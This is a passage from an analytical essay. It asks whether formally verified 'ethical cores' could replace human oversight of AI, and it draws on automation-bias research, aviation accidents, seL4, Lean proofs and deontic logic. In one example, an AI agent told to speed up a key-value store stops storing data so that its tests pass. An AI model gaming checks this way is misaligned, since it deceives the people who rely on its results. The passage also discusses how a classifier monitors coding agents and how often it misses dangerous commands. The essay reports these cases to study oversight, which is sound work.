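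Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion by estimating that protection from a threat to human existence would allow no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. Physicists know most of their constants to nine or ten digits, and the best-measured ones to about 12, so he concludes that no physical lock could give such assurance and that the guarantee has to be mathematical. He is also wary of long proofs, having counted at least three errors that experts had overlooked in roughly three million mathematics and physics papers, and prefers short arguments that many people can follow and a computer can check. But the chip that runs an ethical core, the sensors that supply its facts, and the computer that checks its proof are all physical devices, so by Kornai's reasoning they can't meet his limit either.

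A common objection to all such proposals is that safety cannot be proved, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alan Turing's result that no program can settle every question about what other programs will do. Omohundro (2015), in *Logic for Safety*, replies that these results concern strange constructions that no engineer needs. Any decent programmer already has an argument for why a program will work, and if that argument is correct, it can be written in logic and checked by a computer. This is a fair answer for programs that people write, but large neural networks are produced by training, and nobody has a comparable argument for why one of them will work. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, and expect the verified programs of the future to be ordinary code, with neural networks helping to discover the algorithms.

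Tegmark and Omohundro also leave an important job to people. Building a verified program means discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want AI to do most of this, but would keep the specification "in the hands of humans", with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. Society would agree on safety standards, as it does for new drugs, and the contracts could include a voting procedure for changing their terms. They would go further than most in removing people from action-time oversight, but even they don't make the stronger substitution claim.

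### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 authors who gave this family of proposals its name. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world outside it, including what the designers are unsure of. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and err on the side of including too much.
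- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It should express how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. It may supply a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For a machine that makes DNA to order, the specification would rule out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease. For each order, the verifier would have to show that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The hospital robot's core has the same three parts, with the theorem prover as its verifier. Guaranteed safe AI is the broader idea, because it allows probabilities and doesn't require deontic logic.

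The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose there is a proof that a system stays safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then the system should stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model is wrong at most once in a million steps, the guarantee for a thousand steps is 99.9%. If it may be wrong once in a thousand steps, the guarantee drops to about 37%, although the proof is just as valid. Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of an open-ended environment. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least requires people to write them down.

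Proponents of formal proofs mainly contrast them with testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testers also tend to assume that the future will resemble the test, but human drivers, for example, may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Each new system needs to be tested again, whereas a good specification and verifier could be reused at a much lower cost.

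Human judgement ranks low in this scheme as a source of specifications. The paper ranks ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7 by how much protection each would give if it worked. Having a pool of people judge the system by their intuitions and preferences is Level 1, just above having no specification at all. This ranking is a considered judgement, not an experimental result. The paper also lists as a benefit that outsiders and regulators could inspect and dispute a written specification, which is a form of design-time oversight. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has since taken up this line of work.

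### How well people watch machines

The case for replacing human supervisors with proofs depends heavily on the claim that people don't oversee a system well while it is acting. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A person who monitors a reliable machine has a similar task, because almost nothing happens for long periods and the rare failure requires an immediate response.

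People also tend to defer to machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when someone follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. It affects experts as well as novices. Green reports that training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further difficulty in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation usually automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to notice the machine's mistakes. Judging an algorithm's answer can be harder than answering the question oneself, and people who no longer do the task gradually lose the skill.

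Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the use of algorithms by governments. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the algorithm gives its result, so he is assessing action-time oversight.

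Green finds that the evidence supports none of the three approaches. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign everything. Officials who are free to disagree often do so at the wrong times. London police officers who had to check matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them. Policies on meaningful input tend to call for explanations of the algorithm's advice, but in some experiments explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. As an exception, Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children.

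### Are people and AI better together?

Green's examples come from many settings, but a reader might wonder whether he picked the bad ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) were more systematic in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched for experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI each did a task alone and how well they did it together. They found 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons.

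The meta-analysis combined results from these different tasks using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. The effect is small, but it contradicts the common assumption that adding a person must help.

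The average combines two opposite results. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46). In one set of experiments that used the same procedure for several tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, and about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

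The same group has since studied generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents search the literature, select 420 papers and extract the data. The method is new, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. In the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that included the AI's performance alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This matches the main result of the group's earlier analysis, but it doesn't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because the studies are almost entirely different and the confidence intervals overlap. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, although the analysis can't show that the division was the cause.

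These experiments tested decision-making with AI advice more than supervision. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, and the experiments scored overall performance. A safety supervisor's job is to let almost everything pass and stop the rare disaster. An average performance score would barely reflect a success like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning to be false in 1983.

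### Clicking "approve"

AI agents that write software have recently provided evidence of how people supervise AI in practice. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approve 97% of these requests.

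That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe and deserve approval. In a more revealing test, which used commands known to be dangerous, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a website for software developers. An automated classifier stopped 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

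Anthropic has made the classifier the default for many of its customers. It sells the product and ran the test, so an independent replication would be welcome, but the decline over a session is what research on vigilance would predict. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because a user may want a different feature. But the high rejection rate suggests that the same people who click through individual commands do exercise judgement when they get a whole proposal to read.

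### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is an American system that detects and shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

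In the first case, the British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for the radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The software's criteria for classifying such missiles were broad and did not reflect what Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a nearby battery, and they had a limited picture of the air traffic. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

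A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's overall performance in 2005. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more involvement and control by operators.

The Patriot case illustrates automation bias well, and it shows how little a human decision can add when the person has a minute, one screen and instructions to trust what it shows. But it is a weak argument for a formal core. A core that checked the rule "fire only at a track that meets the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and does not identify itself as friendly" would have found that the Tornado's track met both conditions and allowed the shot, because it would have relied on the same wrong classification as the crew.

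### The Überlingen collision

In the second case, the automatic system was right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of the controllers on the ground. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

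The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb instruction, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend and the crew continued down. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

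The German accident investigators attributed the accident to more than one man's mistake. The controller was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and the collision warning on his screen, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him. The crew also had conflicting guidance. The Tupolev's manual described correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid.

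In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets standards for air travel, ruled that pilots must follow an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the risk of collision has passed.

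This is probably the best precedent for the weaker substitution claim. Aviation authorities concluded that in one kind of emergency, the remote human supervisor should give way to a machine. But the conditions were favourable, because TCAS has a single, uncontroversial goal, takes its main facts from the other aircraft's transponder, and has to act within seconds. It also isn't a formal ethical core, since it was accepted largely on the basis of simulation and experience. Pilots still carry out the manoeuvre and can refuse it if it would be dangerous, and people decided which instruction takes priority. Engineers later improved the system's ability to reverse its advice when one crew doesn't comply, which had been a weakness in cases like this one.

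### Does bad supervision make the case for a formal core?

Poor human oversight shows that an alternative is needed, but not that it should be a formal core, because other remedies are available and a core has faults of its own. Deciding between a core and a human supervisor would require comparing them on the same dangerous task, and the evidence above contains no such comparison. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI systems and excludes studies of rule-based decision aids. Anthropic's classifier did far better than people, but it is a learned model with no proof behind it, and it let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

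Even a weak supervisor may still help. Suppose a person reviewed the 116 commands that the classifier missed and caught the same 13.6% of them. That would stop about 16 more. The true number could be lower if people tend to miss the same commands as the classifier, or if they pay less attention once they know it is checking. It could also be higher, since they would have far fewer requests to read. Similarly, the value of adding a person to a formal core depends on how many of the core's mistakes that person would catch.

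Oversight was also badly arranged in many of these cases. The Patriot crew had no direct link to headquarters, the Zurich controller was doing two jobs, and Claude Code's users faced a stream of nearly identical requests. But in some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. The results for bird pictures suggest that people should make the final decision when they are better at the task than the machine, and the rejected plans suggest that people should be asked for fewer, larger decisions.

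Some weaknesses of human oversight would remain however it was redesigned, though. A person can't judge thousands of actions a second under any staffing plan, and a supervisor who is worse than the machine at the task will find it hard to tell when the machine is wrong. Partly for this reason, Green doubts that training and design could fully solve the problem. For fast, repetitive checks against a clear rule, the difficulty is inherent in having a person oversee actions as they happen.

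Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight as a remedy, and rejects leaving governments to rely on automated judgements. An agency would have to justify its choice to use an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. In the terms used here, this is mostly design-time oversight, which suits people better because they can take their time, consult others and correct a draft.

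A formal core also depends on people, who have to write and review its specification and will have their own biases and blind spots. Their errors will spread further than a supervisor's, because a mistake in the specification affects every machine that runs it, whereas an air traffic controller's misjudgment endangers the aircraft in one sector.

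## What does a proof guarantee if the specification may be wrong?

A company that proves its robots' ethical core correct has proved a conditional statement:

If the world model is accurate and the trusted base works, the system satisfies the specification.

If the model is inaccurate, the proven statement is still true but no longer protects anyone. Even when the proof's conditions hold, the proof doesn't show that the specification expresses what its authors meant.

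In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish three gaps that can let bad software win approval. An evaluation gap exists when a check accepts a program that violates its written requirements, usually because the testers missed a case. A requirement gap is a difference between what the people responsible want and what they wrote down. A model gap is a difference between the real environment and the engineers' description of it. A sound proof eliminates the evaluation gap but does not narrow the other two.

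One of their examples is a key-value store, a database that keeps each value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent was asked to make the store faster, and it achieved a sixfold improvement while passing every correctness test. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program had stopped storing them and calculated them each time instead. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of it either. The program would also have passed a formal proof based on the same requirements and the same predictable values.

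### Five assumptions at 1% each

A small calculation shows how much of the risk can remain after a perfect proof. Suppose the proved part of the hospital's core has no errors at all, so it contributes zero risk. Over a year of work, the robot still relies on five assumptions that nobody has proved:

- The world model describes the ward accurately.
- The sensors identify patients and drugs correctly.
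- The processor carries out its instructions.
- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The rules express what the hospital meant.

If each assumption has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of them fails is no more than

0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05, or 5%.

This upper limit holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If they always happen together, it is 1%. Some failures would also do no harm. The conditional guarantee depends on the first four assumptions, so the robot meets its specification with a probability of at least 96%. Patients also depend on the fifth, because they care about what the hospital meant, not only what it wrote.

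The proof may still reduce the risk a lot. If unproved code had a 10% chance of containing a dangerous error, the limit without a proof would be 15%, and the proof reduces it by two thirds. More work on the proof wouldn't lower the limit further, and the hospital would do better to improve its patient wristbands. The 1% figures are invented. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a rule doesn't express what a hospital meant.

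The fifth assumption also fails differently in a large fleet, because all the robots share the same rules. If each of a thousand robots has a 1% chance of a sensor failure in a given year, about ten will have one. If their shared rules have a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that all thousand robots have the fault at once, and otherwise none do. The expected number of faulty robots is ten in both cases, but a hospital group can cope with ten broken sensors far more easily than with a thousand robots following a bad rule.

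### Where verified systems fail

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet a formal specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. It rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

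Klein and colleagues stated that their 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the C compiler, several hundred lines of assembly code, the code that starts the machine and manages the processor's caches, and the hardware. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code, but the proof still assumed that the hardware was correct. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let an ordinary program read memory belonging to the kernel. The proof contained no mistake, but its model of the hardware left out this kind of leak, so the seL4 developers had to add a workaround for the affected chips.

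In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked systematically for such failures in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps data consistent across several computers and has a machine-checked proof. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the users. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, the tool that ran the proofs could report success after the prover had crashed.

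They found no bugs in the proved protocols, although mature unverified systems often have bugs there. This is good evidence that proof works where engineers apply it. It also shows that the remaining risk is mostly at the border between the proved part and everything else. A hospital core has a similar border in the software that turns a camera image into the statement that patient 12 is in bed 3.

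The proportions probably wouldn't carry over to an ethical core. The study covers only three prototypes, and their specifications concern fairly well-understood properties, such as whether every computer gives the same answer. People disagree much more about what a care robot should do, so I expect a larger share of its errors to be in the specification.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. After touchdown, an airliner slows with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Deploying spoilers or reversers in the air can be deadly. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore kept both systems locked until sensors indicated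 that the aircraft was on the ground.

According to the Polish accident report, that evidence consisted of the load on the two main landing gear legs and the speed of the wheels. As formulas, the conditions were roughly:

Spoilers allowed ↔ (Left load ≥ 6.3 tonnes ∧ Right load ≥ 6.3 tonnes) ∨ Wheel speed ≥ 72 knots

Reversers allowed ↔ Left load ≥ 6.3 tonnes ∧ Right load ≥ 6.3 tonnes

The crew had received a warning of wind shear, so they came in fast and banked slightly to the right. The right leg touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, but the left leg stayed in the air for another nine seconds, so the load condition was false. The right wheels were skimming over a film of water and turning too slowly, so the speed condition was false too. When the left leg came down, the spoilers and reversers began to deploy, but only 1,275 metres of runway remained. The wheel brakes, which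 also depended on wheel speed, took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Of the 70 people on board, one of the pilots and a passenger died.

The investigators blamed the crew's decisions first, but they also cited design features that limited the use of the brakes. The software did what its designers specified, so a prover checking it against the two formulas would have found no error. The mistake was treating those formulas as equivalent to "the aircraft has landed". People could debate whether this was a bad requirement or a bad model of how aircraft land, but either way, catching it required someone to anticipate a touchdown on one leg of the landing gear on standing water.

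The accident also shows that an overcautious rule can cause deaths. A core that blocks whatever its rules don't allow will look safe in a proof, because doing nothing breaks no prohibition. The pilots could not override the lock. An override would have helped them at Warsaw, but it would also have let a pilot open the reversers in flight by mistake.

### From ordinary language to formulas

The A320's designers wrote their conditions themselves, but many developers now hope language models will translate rules from ordinary language into logic, which would save a lot of expert labour. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking AI agents' plans, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a notation for describing tasks to planning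 software, had the right meaning.

The lower figure matches a result in *Planetarium* (2024), in which Max Zuo and colleagues asked models to translate descriptions of simple tasks such as stacking blocks. Software could read 96.1% of the translations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 94.4% described a task that a planner could solve. Only 24.8% described the task in the request. For example, if the request is to put the red block on the blue one, a translation that puts the blue block on the red one is grammatical and solvable but describes the wrong task.

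GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings at the lowest level. The difference between grammar and meaning is likely to persist even as the percentages change, because a computer can reject a badly formed formula without any information about what people intended, but it needs something to compare a well-formed formula with before it can reject it.

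*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from programming. It pairs each of 500 real software problems, most of them bug reports, with a formal specification and a proved solution. Verification exposed flaws in about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's repairs that had passed every hidden test. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit.

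The most common fault was a specification that covered only part of the required behaviour. One of the 500 problems concerns a plotting program that cut off part of a chart because it calculated the chart's borders wrongly. The correct specification requires every point to lie inside the borders and each border to touch the outermost point. Without the second requirement, a program could place the borders far beyond the points and still have a valid proof.

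Ma and colleagues also report that 92% of the specifications failed the audit when the model didn't resolve the problem, and 51% failed when it did. Both rates are higher than the 44% overall failure rate implied by the 56% pass rate, so the figures can't all describe the same set of specifications, and the exact numbers need some caution. The auditors could also compare each specification with a repair already known to be correct, which a hospital couldn't do.

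### Why weak specifications are hard to notice

Some errors in a specification become apparent when someone attempts the proof. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The faulty version allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so anyone who tries to prove it will fail and probably discover why.

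A specification that requires too little gives no such warning. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026), an AI helped write the rules for an online bank, and the main theorem was that transfers never change the total amount of money. The AI's first version of the formal rules didn't require the sender to own the account the money came from. Suppose Anna has 500 euros and Ben has 300. If Ben sends himself 200 from Anna's account, the balances become 300 and 500, the total is still 800, and the theorem holds. Farchi found the omission by reading the rules, and he notes that the proof could never have exposed it.

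The published theorem also fails to require that the source and target accounts be different. Its definition of a transfer subtracts the amount from the source account and adds it to the target account, and its handwritten proof assumes that these are two different accounts. If someone transfers 200 euros from an account to itself and the first part of the definition applies, 200 euros disappear. A proof checker would have rejected the step that relies on the missing condition, so it is worth having a machine check even a six-line proof.

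### Seventeen million lines of proof

For most of the history of formal methods, the main obstacle was the cost of the proof. In the Brazilian magazine article *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it. He also said that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, but an AI did it in 11 days.

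On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which Alpöge considers far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

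They could do this because nobody had to read the proof. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each step against fixed rules. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled, that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

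Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check. A week-old version of an independent checker also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the problem.

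Lean's developers have since made the trusted base smaller. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that compiles and runs the checker could still contain errors, so the developers wrote a second version of the checker in another programming language. Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has yet to see an AI exploit a bug in Lean without someone asking it to. The 1% figure for the hospital's fourth assumption therefore now looks pessimistic.

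The fifth has seen no comparable progress. The Lean and Mathlib communities could trust the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because people had settled it well before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and specialists had examined it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. People had to understand only that statement and its definitions, which are tiny compared with 17 million lines.

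Other recent proofs lack this advantage. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to the Xena post, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. Axiom, another company, announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. To know what the Lean version means, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to Superinteressante, OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, passes Lean's checks, but mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question.

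Several start-ups now want to apply the same methods to ordinary software. Metz, a New York Times reporter, points out that someone must first write down how each application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. As proofs take less work, writing this description becomes a larger part of the job. Engineers had a long time to notice that they were proving the wrong thing when a proof took 20 person-years, but they have much less if an AI can finish in a day. If the AI also writes the program, it may satisfy the requirements in a way that no human programmer would have considered, as the agent with the key-value store did.

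### How far can people correct a specification?

Advocates of formal methods can reply that a specification is easier to get right than a program, and they have some evidence. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring payments to his bank program, the code grew from 106 lines to 265, but the theorem about the total amount of money stayed the same, and so did its proof. A reviewer with limited time would do better to check the specification than the code.

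But short specifications are often short because they leave things out. Farchi's theorem covers one property of a bank, and Ben's theft satisfies that property. Klein and colleagues wanted to describe everything seL4 does, and their specification took about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. A hospital's rules would also have to define pain, consent and harm, which may be impossible.

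Public review works best when many people understand the subject and agree on what the statement should mean, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. Even in mathematics, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Reviewers also find it hard to see what a specification leaves out. Krentsel and colleagues note that people can often judge a particular behaviour more easily than they can state the general rule behind it, so even a requirement as obvious as storing the data can go unwritten.

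Testing a specification against examples makes use of this ability. Ma and colleagues required each specification to accept the correct program and reject the original, faulty one. They introduced small errors into the correct program, one at a time, and checked that the specification rejected most of the altered versions. AI auditors also tried to write bad programs that satisfied the specification. A hospital could similarly test a specification against a few hundred cases on which its doctors, nurses and patients agree. Bringsjord and colleagues tested their four codes against only one case.

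This would catch many weak rules, but only where someone supplies the right example. The A320's conditions would have passed a test on any normal landing. Ma and colleagues accept that no test can guarantee that a specification matches what people intended. Their own tests worked as well as they did partly because the researchers already had the correct answer to each problem.

The remaining option is to correct mistakes after the system is in use. Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the usual cycle of programming and checking. In this outer loop, people watch how the software behaves, limit the damage when it goes wrong, and revise the requirements or the model. When proofs are quick to produce, engineers can change a rule and have a new proof soon afterwards, where they might once have kept a bad rule to avoid months of work. They can also try several versions of a rule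 before choosing one.

But someone has to notice the failure first, and the harm has to be tolerable. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a company realises only after its AI agent pays out its first four-figure refund that the agent should ask a person before making large ones. The company loses some money and adds a rule. A hospital may discover a gap in its robot's rules only when a patient dies, so it has much more reason to look for gaps before the robot starts work, and to keep someone able to stop the robot while staff are still finding them.

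## Can a moral code be written in logic?

A hospital that wants to test its robot's rules must first write them in a formal logic. Some rules, such as "never give more than 10 milligrams an hour", are easy to write in logic. Moral codes are harder because they include duties for people who have already done wrong, their duties can conflict, they use words such as "innocent" that require judgement, and people disagree about which code is right. Some critics also cite a theorem about computers as evidence that no machine could apply a moral code reliably.

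### After the robot breaks a rule

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a simple situation that standard deontic logic cannot represent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, logicians now almost universally agree with him. His example concerned a man who ought to help his neighbours, but the same problem can arise in a hospital:

- The robot ought to give Clara her insulin.
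- It ought to be that, if the robot gives the insulin, it records the dose as given.
- If the robot does not give the insulin, it ought not to record the dose as given.
- The robot goes to the wrong room and does not give the insulin.

These statements describe an ordinary mistake, and they don't contradict one another. But their most natural translation into standard deontic logic leads to a contradiction:

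1. Ob(Give)
2. Ob(Give → Record)
3. ¬Give → Ob(¬Record)
4. ¬Give
5. Ob(Give) → Ob(Record). This follows from line 2, because in this logic Ob(p → q) implies Ob(p) → Ob(q).
6. Ob(Record), from lines 1 and 5.
7. Ob(¬Record), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬Ob(¬Record), from line 6, because in this logic nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
9. Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other.

In this logic, contradictory premises prove any statement. From line 7, a prover can derive "Ob(¬Record), or the robot may end David's life support", because an "or" statement is true whenever one half is true. Line 8 rules out the first half, which leaves the second. After one missed dose, the core could validly prove that the robot may do anything.

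Engineers could make the core check for contradictions and stop when it finds one, but then it would have no verdict on any action while Clara still needed her insulin. Testing the rules in advance might not reveal the problem, because lines 1 to 3 are consistent until the robot misses a dose. Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, used a theorem prover to find the same kind of contradiction in a small code about theft and punishment, and that contradiction also disappears if nobody steals.

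Small changes to the formulas don't help much. Rewriting line 3 as Ob(¬Give → ¬Record) removes the contradiction, but line 6 remains, so the robot has a duty to record a dose that Clara never received. Rewriting line 2 as Give → Ob(Record) leaves the robot with a duty to give the insulin and a duty not to record it. The logic combines these into a duty to give the insulin without recording it, and a nurse might then give Clara a second dose. Dropping the ban on conflicting duties is worse because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, a single conflict then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

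### The repairs and their costs

Many logicians instead treat "if p, then q ought to be" as a special conditional obligation, written Ob(q | p). On one reading, it means q is true in the best situations where p is true. The robot can then have both Ob(Record | Give) and Ob(¬Record | ¬Give) without contradiction.

The core still has to work out what the robot ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes two ways of doing so. Factual detachment derives Ob(q) from Ob(q | p) and the fact that p is true. Deontic detachment derives Ob(q) from Ob(q | p) and a duty to bring about p. Using both brings the contradiction back. With deontic detachment alone, the robot that missed the dose still ought to record the dose. Factual detachment alone gives the right answer for Clara, but it gives a troubling answer for a man who is going to kill his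 mother although he could still refrain. If he kills her, he ought to do it gently, and he will kill her, so it follows that he ought to kill her gently.

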